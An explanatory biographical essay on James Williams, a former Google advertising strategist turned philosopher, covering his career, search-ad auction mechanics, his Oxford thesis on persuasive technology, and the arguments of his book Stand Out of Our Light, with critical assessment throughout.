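# James Williams, from Google advertising strategist to philosopher of attention

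## Who is James Williams, and what did he do at Google?

James Wilson Williams (born 1982) is an American writer and technology ethicist. He worked on advertising at Google for about ten years, took a doctorate at Oxford, and became a critic of the business he had worked in. He is known mostly for *Stand Out of Our Light* (Williams, 2018), which argues that digital products compete for people's attention when they should be helping people pursue their own goals, and that the harm goes well beyond annoyance. The book grew out of the essay that won him the first Nine Dots Prize, worth $100,000, in 2017. In 2014 he had co-founded Time Well Spent, a campaign to make technology design respect users' attention, goals and values.

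His publisher presents him as a "former Google strategist", and interviewers usually begin there too, so readers are likely to take the book as testimony from inside the industry. How accurate that is depends on what he did at Google, and there is little public information about that.

### From Abilene to Seattle

Williams was born in Cape Canaveral, Florida, and raised in Texas, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII student James Williams wins inaugural $100,000 Nine Dots Prize*. He spent most of his childhood in Abilene, in the west of the state. In high school he loaded the game Tetris onto his graphing calculator. Williams (2018) recalled in *Distraction by Design*, the first part of his book, that he played it in class until he failed a calculus test, the first test he had ever failed. He began a computer engineering degree at the University of Washington, then moved in his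 second year to Seattle Pacific University to study English literature. He told Seattle Pacific University, for *James Williams ’05*, that he wanted to ask why people build technology before learning how to build it. He graduated in 2005. He also holds a master's degree from the University of Washington in human-centred design and engineering, which is concerned with fitting technology to its users.

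### At Google, from 2006 to about 2016

Williams joined Google's Seattle office when it opened in 2006, according to Nautilus' *Modern Media Is a DoS Attack on Your Free Will* (2017), and later worked in the London office. The Daily Princetonian's *Q&A with James Williams, author of the Class of 2023 Pre-read* (2019) describes his job at Google as technology and business strategist, while Seattle Pacific University describes it as "marketing strategist and analyst".

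The most specific statement about his work comes from the Guardian, which reported in October 2017 that he had built the metrics system for Google's global search advertising business. If that is right, he worked on Google's main source of income. In 2005, the year before he arrived, the company took in $6.14 billion, more than 98% of it from advertising auctions. But no public account explains what the system measured, who used it, or whether Williams programmed it, specified it or led the people who did. "Metrics system" could mean anything from a set of reports for sales staff to the figures executives used to run the whole business.

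The date Williams left Google is slightly uncertain. The Guardian gives 2016, which fits his 2006 start and his remark to Nautilus that he had worked there for ten years. Sifted's *We must stop tech platforms from distracting us by design* (2019) instead says he founded Time Well Spent shortly after leaving. That campaign dates from 2014, which would limit his time at Google to about eight years. The Oxford Internet Institute's *James Williams* gives "over ten years", so 2016 is the better-supported date. The same page dates his doctoral studies from October 2011, so if he left in 2016, he would have been both a Google employee and an Oxford student for about five years. He would also have started a campaign against the industry's methods while still working at Google.

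His biographies all mention that he received the Founders' Award, which they describe as Google's highest honour. The Oxford Internet Institute says it was for "advertising products and tools", while the Nine Dots Prize's *Dr James Williams* specifies search advertising. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had explained the award in the *2004 Founders' Letter*. They meant it for teams that, as a rule of thumb, had accomplished something that "created tremendous value for Google". The company paid it in stock units that vested over time and divided them according to each member's contribution. The few people who received the most could get several million dollars each. The first two awards totalled about $12 million.

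None of the biographies gives the year of Williams's award, his teammates, the product or the sum, so the upper end of the scale is not evidence that the award made him rich. If the founders' rule of thumb still held, it is fair to conclude that Google considered his team's advertising work exceptionally valuable to the company.

### From a search to a sale

Search advertisements appear beside search results and are chosen partly by the words the person typed. An advertiser picks keywords and sets a bid, the most it will pay for one click. When someone types a matching query, Google runs an auction among the advertisers who want to appear. The person doesn't see the auction, only the search results a moment later.

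*Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009) set out the auction rules that the major search engines used in those years. Hal Varian was an economist at both Berkeley and Google. The search engine predicts how often people will click each advertisement, and treats that rate as the advertisement's attractiveness multiplied by the prominence of its position. It ranks advertisers by their bid multiplied by the attractiveness of their advertisement, so the highest bid does not necessarily win. Each advertiser then pays, per click, the smallest amount that would have kept its place. If there are places to spare, the last advertiser pays a minimum price.

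In an invented example, a shoe shop bids $1.40 for a click on the query "trail running shoes", and the search engine predicts that 3% of people would click its advertisement in the top position. A rival bids $1.50, but its predicted click rate in the same position is only 2%. Multiplying bid by click rate values the shop's advertisement at 4.2 cents per appearance and the rival's at 3 cents, so the shop takes the top position despite its lower bid. To keep that position, the shop only needs to match the rival's 3 cents per appearance, so it pays $1 a click (3 cents divided by 3%).

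The reason for this rule is that Google earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks. Google (2008) gave a rough version of the rule on its company blog, saying that an advertisement with twice the quality of a competitor's gets about twice the clicks and pays about half as much for each. Google first based its "Quality Score" on past click rates and later refined it with statistical models. The company argued that this system gave advertisers a strong reason to make their advertisements relevant to the people who would see them. The argument has some merit, since an advertisement for car insurance would do badly on the query about running shoes, however much the insurer bid.

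The written rules leave out Google's own influence on the price. In trial testimony published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Jerry Dischler, an executive in charge of Google's advertising business, agreed that the company had "pricing knobs or tunings" that it could use to affect what search advertisers paid. In an August 2024 opinion quoted in the Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a federal court ruled that Google had used monopoly power to charge more for search text advertisements than it could have in a competitive market. Neither document connects Williams with the practice. The ruling makes it harder to treat the price of a click as simply rival advertisers' judgment of how useful an advertisement was.

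Suppose the search engine shows the shoe shop's advertisement 10,000 times and 300 people click. The click rate is 3%, as predicted, and at $1 a click the shop owes $300. Of those 300 people, 15 buy a pair of shoes. Each purchase is a conversion, which is an action the advertiser wants after a click, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a request for a quotation. Each of the 15 conversions therefore cost the shop $20.

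The shop can now work out how much to bid. If it makes $30 on a pair before advertising costs, the campaign earned $450 and cost $300. Since 5% of clicks led to a sale, a click was worth 5% of $30, or $1.50, which is the most the shop should bid. If it redesigns its website so that 10% of visitors buy, a click becomes worth $3 and the shop can afford to bid twice as much. Advertisers use these measurements to set their bids, and Google gains customers who can see that paying more would be profitable.

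No figure in this example records whether the searchers got what they wanted. Among the 285 people who clicked and did not buy, one may have found out in ten seconds that the shop had nothing in her size, which was useful to her but a wasted dollar for the shop. Another may have clicked on a promise that the page did not keep, and the report would count him the same way. The 15 buyers presumably wanted shoes, but the number would be 15 whether they loved them or sent them back. Another 9,700 people did not click at all, perhaps because an ordinary search result had already told them what they needed. Clicks and purchases are better evidence of what people want than a billboard could provide, but they still only count what the advertiser hoped would happen.

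### Wanamaker's problem and the browser cookie

For most of the history of advertising, a shop had no way to know how many of the people who saw its advertisement went on to buy. Williams illustrates this with a remark attributed to John Wanamaker, who owned a department store around the start of the twentieth century, that half of his advertising money was wasted but he did not know which half. Agencies experimented with mainframe computers in the 1960s, and companies such as Nielsen asked panels of households to keep diaries of what they watched and bought. These methods were slow and expensive, and they described audiences only in bulk. An advertiser might learn roughly who had seen an advertisement, but not whether it had sold anything. Williams writes that most advertising "remained faith-based".

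The web solved Wanamaker's problem with the cookie, a piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads again later. Developers first used cookies for shopping baskets, because without them a shop's website could not recognise the person on the payment page as the one who had chosen the shoes. In advertising, the system leaves a cookie containing an identifier when someone clicks an advertisement. When that browser later reaches the shop's "thank you for your order" page, code on the page finds the identifier and reports a conversion.

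Advertisers soon wanted to follow people between sites as well as within them, using third-party cookies, which are set by someone other than the site being visited. In 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, proposed removing them. The proposal alarmed the online advertising industry, and third-party cookies survived and became common. By the time Williams was writing, the data available about a person could include pages viewed, searches, physical location and interests guessed from browsing. From 2014 advertisers could also use Google's advertising platform to learn whether someone who had seen an advertisement later walked into the shop.

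Williams has criticized one attempt to rein this in, the European rules that require websites to get a visitor's consent for tracking cookies. He told The Daily Princetonian that the rules were a good idea in principle, but in practice gave everyone another fifteen or so decisions to make each day. He said sites used advertising techniques to find whichever consent box got the most people to agree, and he called the result "manufactured consent".

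### Engagement, attention and persuasion

Analytics systems such as Omniture, Coremetrics and Google Analytics gathered all these measurements into one set of charts, covering both a company's advertising and the rest of its website. Williams thinks that, as a result, numbers devised for judging advertisements became the default for judging the whole website, and designers began designing websites to improve them.

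Such a number is usually called an engagement metric. It measures how people use a company's product, such as by time on site, clicks or frequency of visits. Williams remembers four metrics on the screens around him at work: views, time on site, clicks and total conversions. A search advertiser pays for clicks and hopes for conversions, and loses nothing if the customer leaves within a minute. Time on site matters much more to a business that sells space beside a stream of videos or posts, since every extra minute gives it room for another advertisement. Williams distinguishes advertising designed to capture attention from advertising that serves an intention the user already has. Search advertising can be the second kind, because it starts from a typed request.

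Williams's broader term for this contest is the attention economy, the market in which digital products compete for people's time and attention, mostly to sell advertising. He says a product wins by attracting the most users and holding each of them for as long as it can. He does not think advertising is the only possible motive. He told Sifted that a government that controls the media, such as China's, can have aims just as far from those of its citizens.

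The underlying idea dates from 1971, when the economist Herbert Simon observed that information consumes its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Simon concluded that people would need to allocate their attention efficiently among all the sources that could consume it. Williams accepts the observation but sees a different danger, and he returns to Tetris to explain it. A Tetris player can handle an endless supply of blocks, but loses once they fall too fast to steer. In the same way, he argues, the main risk of abundant information is that people lose control over where their attention goes. A better filter might solve Simon's allocation problem, but Williams's problem is harder to fix that way if the filter belongs to a company with its own reasons for wanting people's attention.

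Persuasive technology is technology designed to change what its users think or do, in a direction the designer has chosen. Williams grants that all design persuades in a loose sense, since every object makes some actions easier than others, but the narrower term covers only products shaped to change a particular thought or behaviour. Shopping malls did this with the placement of escalators long before anyone did it with software. A modern example is a feed that refreshes when the user pulls it down. The reward varies unpredictably from one pull to the next, as it does on a slot machine, and unpredictable rewards make people repeat an action more often. Williams does not consider such techniques bad in themselves, and he does not object when governments use some of them to "nudge" people towards choices that are good for them. He objects to the goals that designers are paid to pursue in the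 attention economy.

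## Why did he turn to philosophy, and what did his Oxford thesis argue?

Williams says he turned to philosophy because he felt distracted. In *The Faulty GPS*, the second chapter of his book, Williams (2018) recalled realising one day at Google that he had more technology in his life than ever, yet found it harder than ever to do what he wanted to do. The feeling was worse than ordinary annoyance, and he had no word for it. He looked at the metrics on the dashboards around him and tried to imagine his own life in those numbers. People want to learn the piano or spend more time with their families, he wrote, and nobody wakes up wondering how much time they can spend on social media that day. He called the targets in those metrics "petty, subhuman goals", because no person has them.

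The chapter takes its title from a comparison with a faulty satellite navigation device. The device works perfectly on a driver's first trip, but stops several streets short of the address on the second and ends up miles away on the third. When the driver gives up and asks for the way home, it plots a route of several hours to a different city. Anyone would return the device or throw it away, but Williams thinks people put up with phones and websites that misdirect their attention in the same way. He grants that people don't always know where they want to go in life, but says technology should then help them work it out in the way they want to.

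To show that engagement metrics do harm, Williams has to show that raising them takes people away from what they want, and the comparison, though appealing, doesn't show this. A company's measure of success is rarely its customer's goal. Diners don't set out to increase a restaurant's takings, but a restaurant that wants to increase them may well cook better food. With a navigation device, it is easy to check whether people are being taken away from what they want, because the driver typed in an address. A video site has no address to check against, and an hour of watching adds the same amount to its figures whether the viewer enjoyed it or regrets it.

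### Which came first, Oxford or the doubts?

Williams told Nautilus in 2017 that he had started his doctorate at Oxford because he sensed "something deeper going on". But the same article dates that realisation to 2012, and the Oxford Internet Institute lists him as a doctoral student from October 2011 to February 2018. If these dates are right, he had been studying for at least a few months when the dashboards began to trouble him, and his reading may have shaped how he saw them. He told TechCrunch in 2019 that his story sounds "neater and more intentional than it actually was".

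He stayed at Google for about four more years rather than leaving in protest. In his doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, Williams (2017) thanked the Google colleagues who had "encouraged and accommodated" his research, and said that one of the company's maxims, "Focus on the user and all else will follow", motivated the work. So he was objecting to what the industry measured, not to what Google said it stood for.

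### Early writing and Time Well Spent

By July 2013 he was discussing his research in public. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview *Staying free in a world of persuasive technologies* (2013), he asked when a "nudge" becomes a "push". His examples included Amazon's one-click button, which reduces checkout to a split-second decision, and the screen Facebook showed to people trying to close their accounts, with pictures of friends who would miss them. He also spoke favorably of persuasion that serves a person's own goals, such as exercise apps.

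Williams thought the public argued too much about the data companies collected and too little about the persuasion they used it for. He therefore suggested that some companies might have a moral duty to collect more data about people, because otherwise they could not know whether they were persuading people to act against their own values. Williams, who worked in advertising, thought the industry was measuring the wrong things, whereas most of its critics wanted it to know less about its users. He advised choosing measurements based on what you value, instead of valuing something because you already measure it.

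He was also a visiting researcher at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, according to Digital Mindfulness' *#62 Time Well Spent with James Williams*, and wrote posts for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, including one on blocking advertisements. He co-founded Time Well Spent with Tristan Harris, who also worked at Google. Nautilus dates the founding to 2014. The campaign's name is a reply to "time on site" that covers whether the time was worth spending as well as how much there was. In his thesis, Williams listed "time well spent", happiness and fulfilment among the things designers could try to maximise.

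### What counts as persuasive?

Williams submitted the thesis in Trinity Term 2017, Oxford's summer term. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information, supervised it, with Victoria Nash as second supervisor. Williams asks whether and how people can stay autonomous when the media around them steer their attention and actions towards goals that someone else has set. He considers people autonomous, roughly, when their desires are their own and they can act on them. He claims only to lay the groundwork for an answer.

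Researchers broadly agreed that a technology is persuasive if its designers intend it to shape what people do or think, and if it does so without coercion. Williams begins by finding fault with every part of this definition.

Williams thinks the condition about intention lets in too much, because all design has some purpose. In practice, he says, researchers draw the line by how specific the purpose is. By that standard, the egg-holder in a refrigerator door is more persuasive than a shelf because it holds only eggs, but that specificity has nothing to do with persuasion. The condition also leaves too much out, because it considers only the designers' intentions. An app may push for more users because the company behind it hopes to be bought by a larger one, and the product will reflect that goal even if the designers don't know about it or dislike it.

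He also objects to lumping together changes in thought and changes in behaviour. To persuade a friend on a beach that the sky is green, you have to appeal to the truth, but to persuade her to jump in the ocean, you have to appeal to something she already wants, such as making the most of the last day of a holiday. Williams draws a moral parallel between deception, which is knowingly leading people away from the truth, and distraction, which is knowingly leading them away from their goals. He suggests that we may be mistaken to treat deception as a serious wrong but distraction as a nuisance. This partly supplies the step missing from the navigation story, because it explains the harm in terms of what people would otherwise have done.

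Williams would drop the condition about coercion. No one can say exactly where persuasion ends and coercion begins, especially when a design works on habits and impulses. Some coercion is welcome, as when people install software that locks them out of websites they want to avoid. And if researchers define persuasive technology as harmless from the start, they will overlook the products that most need criticism. He suspects that the phrase "persuasive technology", like the word "nudge", caught on partly because it sounds mild.

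In his own definition, a persuasive system has three features:

- It pursues the goal of altering how a user relates to his or her own goals.
- It shapes what the user can do in order to reach that goal.
- It measures the result at least as precisely as it specifies the goal.

An app meant to get someone running every day does not qualify if it records only whether she ran at some point in the week.

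The requirement to measure is surprising, and closely resembles how an advertising system tracks conversions by comparing a report of what happened with a target. Oddly, the running app might get its user out of the door every morning and still not count as persuasive if it doesn't meet this requirement. Shop escalators, one of Williams's own examples of persuasive design, count only if the system includes the managers who watch the sales figures. He allows for this because he expects most persuasive systems to include people. But the definition does identify what digital products added, the ability to see whether an attempt at persuasion worked and then try something else.

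Because the definition does not separate good persuasion from bad, Williams asks how closely the system's goals match the user's and how tightly it constrains what the user can do. His example of a "seductive" technology is an addictive game that players regret playing, and his example of a "guidance" technology is a navigation device. He admits that he has not worked out how to measure the match or the constraint, so the difficulty with the video site remains.

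### Real and apparent threats to freedom

Williams thinks that some complaints about persuasive technology are not really about freedom. His main example is an experiment that researchers from Facebook and Cornell published in 2014. For one week they reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly fewer negative words, and the same held for positive ones. By Williams's figures, the largest change was about two words in a thousand. Even so, a British member of parliament called for an investigation, and one privacy activist wondered publicly whether the experiment had killed anyone.

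Williams thinks much of this anger came from injured dignity. People dislike thinking they can be manipulated, and they respond with reactance, psychologists' term for a defensive reaction against whoever seems to be taking their freedom away. He cites as evidence a survey by Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, which described the experiment in different ways to different people. Among those who had not heard of it, 24% said it should not go ahead. That fell to 19% when the description said "a social network" instead of "Facebook", and to 17% when it said the researchers added posts instead of hiding them. It rose to 32% when the description included a promise from Facebook not to use the findings for advertising. Williams suggests that the promise may have reminded people what Facebook sells.

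The survey shows that wording changes people's answers, but it doesn't show that the objectors were wrong. People can object to being experimented on without being asked, however small the effect, and Williams treats consent as a separate question. His own test for a real threat to autonomy is whether someone can say "they manipulated me into choosing this, and I would rather have chosen that". The test can miss manipulation, because people often don't notice the persuasion that works best on them. Williams himself notes that adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request doubles the chance that the other person will agree, and that engagement was 388% higher when YouTube, which Google owns, let viewers skip advertisements after a few seconds. People who feel free have little reason to complain, so the most effective manipulation could produce very few complaints that meet his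 test.

To describe the threats he does consider real, he widens the meaning of distraction. It can keep people from doing what they meant to do, from living by their values, or from thinking clearly enough to choose goals. He developed this scheme into the three kinds of attention in his book.

Williams had a practical reason for separating wounded dignity from lost freedom. Reactance depends on there being a culprit, and he argues that in technology design there is often "no one to blame". He quotes the scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a bank's representatives tell the tenant farmers they are evicting that every man in the bank hates what the bank does, but the bank does it anyway. He told Nautilus more plainly that nobody goes into design to make life worse, and that the problems lie mostly in business models and in corporate structures that leave little room for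 nobler aims.

His years at Google probably made this view easier to reach, since he knew the people outsiders were blaming. The view is a useful correction to accounts that blame villains, and it explains why replacing one set of designers with another might change very little. But it excuses too much, since Williams himself insists, in defining persuasive technology, that organisations have intentions that shape their products. People choose the number on the dashboard and decide to keep it after seeing its effects. Incentives explain those decisions, but the people who make them are still responsible. Williams even notices that in Steinbeck's scene the bank's men, not the farmers, call the bank a monster.

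### Why advertising ethics missed attention

If incentives are at fault, advertising is the obvious place to look, because it pays for so much of the web. Williams found that ethicists had written surprisingly little about it. One explanation he offers is boredom. Philosophers consider the subject petty, and advertisers think ethics holds back business. He reports that a wall at Google's European headquarters in Ireland displayed the words "If you are not breaking any laws, then go ahead and do it!"

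The ethicists who did take an interest mostly asked how advertisers should behave. They discussed lying, advertising to children, products such as cigarettes and, later, online tracking. In a 1994 survey of people in the advertising industry, deception came out as the most important topic, and neither manipulation nor autonomy was on the list. Williams wants to start with the person who sees the advertisement, following Floridi, who holds that an act can be wrong because of how it affects someone, whatever the motives behind it. A truthful advertisement for a good product would pass most of the older tests, but it may still take attention from something that mattered more to the reader, and the money behind it may give a publisher a reason to redesign the whole website.

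This change of viewpoint requires a new definition of advertising. Williams defines an advertisement as an unrequested appeal that seeks something of value from people (at least their attention) and overrides the medium's usual reasons for choosing what to show them. By this definition, a man with a market stall of porcelain bowls is advertising if he grabs a passer-by's hand to make her feel one, but not if he sits quietly behind them. Williams doesn't define advertising by payment, as the industry usually does, because if a newspaper gave away a tenth of its advertising space, the notices there would still be advertisements.

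### From underwriting to overwriting

Under that definition, advertising is an exception to what a medium normally does, like the commercial that interrupts a television programme. Williams's most ambitious claim is that advertising has become the rule on the web. Newspaper advertisements used to "underwrite" journalism by paying for articles that editors had chosen for other reasons. He says digital advertising "overwrites" those reasons with its own.

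He explains the change through the technology. Advertisers who learned what sold more soap could not redesign a newspaper around it, but almost everything about a website can be changed because it is software. Readers also began to reach individual articles through search engines and social media, so each article had to attract its own clicks. Analytics software brought advertising's metrics and methods to websites. Advertisers were already running rival versions of an advertisement to see which did better, and designers began to test colours, images and button positions in the same way. At Google, a test of shades of blue prompted a lead designer to quit. The result that readers notice most is clickbait, whose writers choose topics and headlines for the clicks they will bring. Clickbait is written to sell advertisements, and it still draws in readers who block them.

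Automation also pushes metrics and human goals apart. Williams points out that machine learning suits tasks with a clear result, such as whether a shopper buys a pair of tennis shoes, much as it suits video games, which have a score. Spending more time with one's family produces no such signal. This may be the best reason in the thesis for expecting metrics to diverge from human goals, and it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions.

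Many people complained about clickbait, but Williams could trace it to reporting software and the habits that came with it. This is the clearest way his job helped his critique. His evidence is mostly examples, though, and comparing publishers that adopted these tools with publishers that did not would make a stronger case. He also makes older media sound purer than they were. Soap manufacturers sponsored radio serials in the 1930s, and television networks cancelled programmes that drew small audiences. The difference online is perhaps that feedback is faster and more detailed. Networks waited for figures from a panel of households, while a website can test two headlines on the same morning's readers.

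### Where search advertising fits

Search advertising, Williams's own field, does not fit this picture well. Someone who types "train shaped baking pan" into Google has said what she wants, and an advertisement for that pan may be the most useful thing on the page. Williams accepts this. He writes that digital measurement reached a point where it could follow people's intentions or merely their attention. Search advertising succeeded by following intentions, but the industry increasingly pursued page views and time on site instead. He expects that it will have to return to intentions sooner or later.

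He also defends search advertising against a 1998 prediction by Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over the people searching. Williams thinks the Quality Score, which rewards advertisements that people find relevant, largely prevented this. He is not a neutral judge, since he had worked on these systems and won an award for it, but it is reasonable to distinguish search advertising from other advertising, and the distinction even follows from his own definition. He says that an advertisement asks people a question and does not answer one of theirs. An advertisement for baking pans does answer the question of someone searching for one, so his definition, taken literally, would leave out much of the business he worked in.

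Williams almost loses the distinction in the book chapter, where he lists total conversions beside time on site and says that these goals were not his "or anyone else's". For the woman who wanted the pan, the conversion was exactly her goal. Williams is more careful in the thesis, and the argument about faulty navigation applies far better to an endless feed than to a search engine.

A search query has limits too, because it reveals only what someone wants at that moment. A person searching for a quick loan may have a longer-term goal of getting out of debt. Williams recognises this and proposes that advertising should build up from single queries to people's larger goals, by asking about them openly instead of guessing from behaviour. He says such advertising would be "just as effective", which is doubtful because advertisers also pay to create wants that people don't yet have. He reports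 that many advertisers felt they had already reached the customers who knew what they wanted, and were moving on to generating new demand. A system that served only stated goals would have little to offer these advertisers.

If Williams is right, search advertising, which he defends, also helped spread the habits he objects to. He says that Google gave Analytics away because advertisers who used it tended to spend more on Google ads, and that Analytics did much to make engagement the standard measure of a website.

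## What won him the Nine Dots Prize, and what does his book argue?

The Nine Dots Prize goes to the best answer to a set question, and the judges read the entries without knowing who wrote them. The first question, in October 2016, was "Are digital technologies making politics impossible?" One of the judges, the Cambridge politics professor David Runciman, explained the choice in *David Runciman on the Nine Dots Prize question* (2016). He wrote that in the age of Brexit and Donald Trump it was hard not to feel that something had gone wrong with democracy, and that the board wanted fresh ideas about what that was.

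More than 700 people entered, and each had 3,000 words for their answer. Williams applied because a friend at Oxford encouraged him to, according to *Nine Dots Prize winner James Williams on Stand Out of Our Light* (Deller, 2018). The University of Cambridge reported that the organisers announced his win at the British Library in May 2017. Besides the $100,000, he received a contract with Cambridge University Press to expand his answer into a book, and a term at CRASSH, the university's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. The ten judges had chosen his essay without knowing that he had worked at Google.

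### The winning answer

Williams answered, in effect, that digital technologies were making any politics worth having impossible. In the two passages that CRASSH published, he wrote that digital products favour people's impulses over their intentions because designers increasingly exploit psychological weaknesses. The resulting distraction has the same three levels as in his thesis, and at worst it weakens people's ability to reflect and control themselves. He concluded that people in that condition cannot govern their own lives or govern themselves collectively.

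He then rejected easy responses, such as telling users to adapt or unplug, and called for "freedom of attention", the liberty to direct one's own attention. He found a precedent in *On Liberty* (1859), where John Stuart Mill put "the inward domain of consciousness" first among the regions of human liberty. Williams adds in the book that freedom of speech means nothing without freedom of attention. This is plausible, since people need to be able to think before they have anything of their own to say.

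He had a year to turn the essay into a book, which he told Deller was "like running a sprint at the end of the marathon" of his doctorate. Cambridge University Press published *Stand Out of Our Light* on 31 May 2018, in print and as a free download. In the preface, Williams promises more exploration than argument and quotes Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that "sometimes a scream is better than a thesis". The book is much livelier than his doctoral thesis and makes bigger claims with fewer qualifications.

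### Diogenes and Alexander

The title comes from a story about Diogenes, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC who owned almost nothing and lived in a large ceramic barrel. Alexander the Great, who admired him, found him sunning himself in Corinth and offered to grant him any wish. Diogenes told him to stand out of his light.

Williams sees today's technology companies as Alexanders, powerful and often generous. He gladly admits that a phone lets him talk to his family in Seattle or read any Shakespeare play. But he thinks the companies block the light of people's attention and don't notice because it doesn't occur to them to ask. The comparison makes the companies look better than his own account of their business does, because Alexander gained nothing by standing where he stood and could easily have moved, whereas a company that sells advertising earns money from the attention it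 takes.

### Spotlight, starlight and daylight

Psychologists often compare attention to a spotlight that picks out what matters for the task at hand. Williams widens the idea, arguing that when people pay attention to one thing, they give up everything they could have attended to instead. Someone who watches one more episode of *Game of Thrones* may miss a talk with an anxious child. But any use of time means giving up others, so this alone doesn't show that anyone has done wrong. Williams also needs to show that digital products lead people to choose worse than they otherwise would, which he does by dividing attention into three kinds.

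The spotlight is the ability to direct awareness and action towards an immediate task, and so to do what one wants to do. In one of Williams's examples, someone goes to put the kettle on for tea but gets a notification that she hasn't played Candy Crush for a few days. Such distractions waste time and break concentration. Governments can also distract people deliberately, and he cites an estimate that the Chinese government produces 448 million social media posts a year to divert attention from subjects it wants people to ignore. But he doubts that isolated distractions like these threaten anyone's will.

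Williams uses "starlight" to mean the ability to steer by one's higher goals and values, and so to be who one wants to be. He noticed its loss in himself when he began to spend more and more time composing clever posts to get "likes", though he had joined social networks to communicate with people. He calls this pettiness, which is treating a low-level goal as if it were valuable in itself. He saw the same fault in religious acquaintances in Texas, who rejected a presidential candidate in 2016 as morally unacceptable and within months put winning first. His own case is convincing because he can compare what he did with what he wanted. The Texas example is weaker, because party loyalty led people to excuse their own side's candidates long before social media.

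Daylight consists of the abilities, such as reflection and reasoning, that people need to work out what their goals should be. Williams borrows a phrase from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and says it lets us "want what we want to want". A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't has a desire about her own desires, and without daylight she would have only the craving.

His main example of lost daylight is public outrage. In July 2015 news spread that an American dentist had killed Cecil, a well-known lion, in Zimbabwe. Twitter users posted 670,000 messages under the lion's name in 24 hours, and strangers wrote false reviews of the dentist's practice. Williams accepts that outrage can serve justice, as when it got people to listen to the women who accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein. But he follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who values anger that soon gives way to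 thinking about how to make things better. He argues that anger brings clicks and sells advertising, while the calmer stage that should follow makes no money. This explains well why outrage spreads online, but it is less clear that the people who condemned the dentist had lost the ability to form goals, since many of them could presumably have explained why they opposed trophy hunting.

Williams considers the loss of daylight the most serious harm because people who can no longer form values have nothing to check their lives against, so they can't detect it. Someone who has only neglected her values can still notice and change course. Because victims can't detect the harm, they would have no complaint that could meet the test in his thesis, which makes the harm very hard to prove.

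Williams calls the three lights a heuristic, and he told Nautilus they are "not a scientific argument". They are useful for noticing that one habit can do several kinds of harm. An hour of scrolling may delay a task, become part of a life one never chose, and take up time one could have spent thinking about either. But a heuristic isn't evidence that these harms are common or that digital products cause them. Williams seems to forget this by the end of the daylight chapter, where he writes that this kind of distraction "literally dehumanizes".

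### From the will to democracy

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bases the authority of government on the will of the people. Williams reasons that if the attention economy weakens the human will, it also weakens the source of a democratic government's authority. He told Nautilus that democracy assumes citizens can deliberate, understand different ideas and reason with one another. He compares the competition for attention to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a computer so many requests that it can't respond to anyone else.

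Williams thinks distraction damages politics in ways that go beyond its effects on individual lives. He draws on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who distinguished what people want for themselves from the "general will", which they form as citizens considering the common interest. People might each get what they want and still be unable to act together if they no longer think of themselves as belonging to the same public.

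Deliberation surely makes democracy better, but Williams needs the stronger premise that a government's authority depends on it. Voters have always been busy, tired and partly misinformed, yet elections were still worth having because they let people remove a government peacefully. The premise is also risky, since a government could dismiss any result it disliked by saying that the voters had been distracted. Williams doesn't go that far. He even quotes the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller's warning against treating angry voters as patients instead of reasoning with them, though his own account of his Texan acquaintances comes close to treating them as patients.

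In *The Ground of First Struggle*, the book's tenth chapter, Williams (2018) goes further and claims that no worthwhile political reform is possible until the systems that guide people's attention change. This can't be quite right, because he wants governments to help change those systems, which would itself be a political reform.

### Artificial intelligence and misaligned goals

Williams complains that the century began with the AI behind a champion Go program recommending videos "to keep me watching YouTube longer". The program was AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind division, and Williams says that improving YouTube's recommendations was one of the first jobs DeepMind gave it. He relies on magazine articles from 2015 and 2016, and his wording is imprecise. A program trained to play Go can't pick videos, so DeepMind could at most have reused the methods behind it. He is more convincing when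 he says that companies funded by advertising were doing much of the leading AI research and had an obvious reason to use the results to sell more ads.

He thought persuasion might become AI's "killer app", the use that makes a technology popular. He also worried that the more smoothly assistants such as Siri and Alexa act for people, the harder it becomes for people to see and question whose goals the assistants serve.

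Williams describes the basic fault in digital products as "a deep misalignment" between people's goals and the goals their technologies have for them. AI researchers usually use "misalignment" for a system that pursues something its developers didn't intend, but Williams is worried about products that do exactly what their makers want. The conflict he describes is between the user and the company, so a more capable recommendation system could make it worse.

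### The reforms

Williams wants advertising to support people's intentions, as search advertising can. Until it does, he defends people's right to block it. He says blocking is no more theft than leaving the room during a television commercial. He challenges the makers of devices and software to turn blocking on by default, and asks whether people might even have a moral obligation to block ads. Websites would still need an income, so he suggests letting people choose between paying money and giving their attention. But poorer people would be the most likely to choose the free version, and he argues earlier in the book that poverty leaves people with less willpower to resist distraction.

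He would also change what companies are accountable for. They could follow the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and become benefit corporations, a legal form that lets a company balance profit against social good. Regulators could require companies to disclose what their designs are meant to persuade people to do, and to measure certain harms to attention and publish the results. Companies that went over a limit might pay "attention offsets", modelled on carbon offsets.

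Williams drafts an oath for designers. They would promise to care about users' success, learn users' goals and values and design in line with them, and never use people's weaknesses against them. They would also promise to measure the full effect of their work on users' lives, be honest about their intentions and methods, and encourage people to reflect on their own goals. Williams acknowledges that doctors often recite the Hippocratic Oath when they graduate from medical school, while many technology designers have no formal training in design and so no similar occasion to take an oath.

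Akasapriya, who designs websites and reviewed the book for the Western Buddhist Review in 2018, raised a deeper objection. Williams insists that no one is to blame for the attention economy, and the reviewer asked how some designers could then change it by adopting a code of conduct. This is a good objection, because an oath might give a designer grounds for refusing an instruction, but only if designers are responsible for what they agree to build. The reviewer also wondered whether loyalty to Google had made Williams too quick to excuse people.

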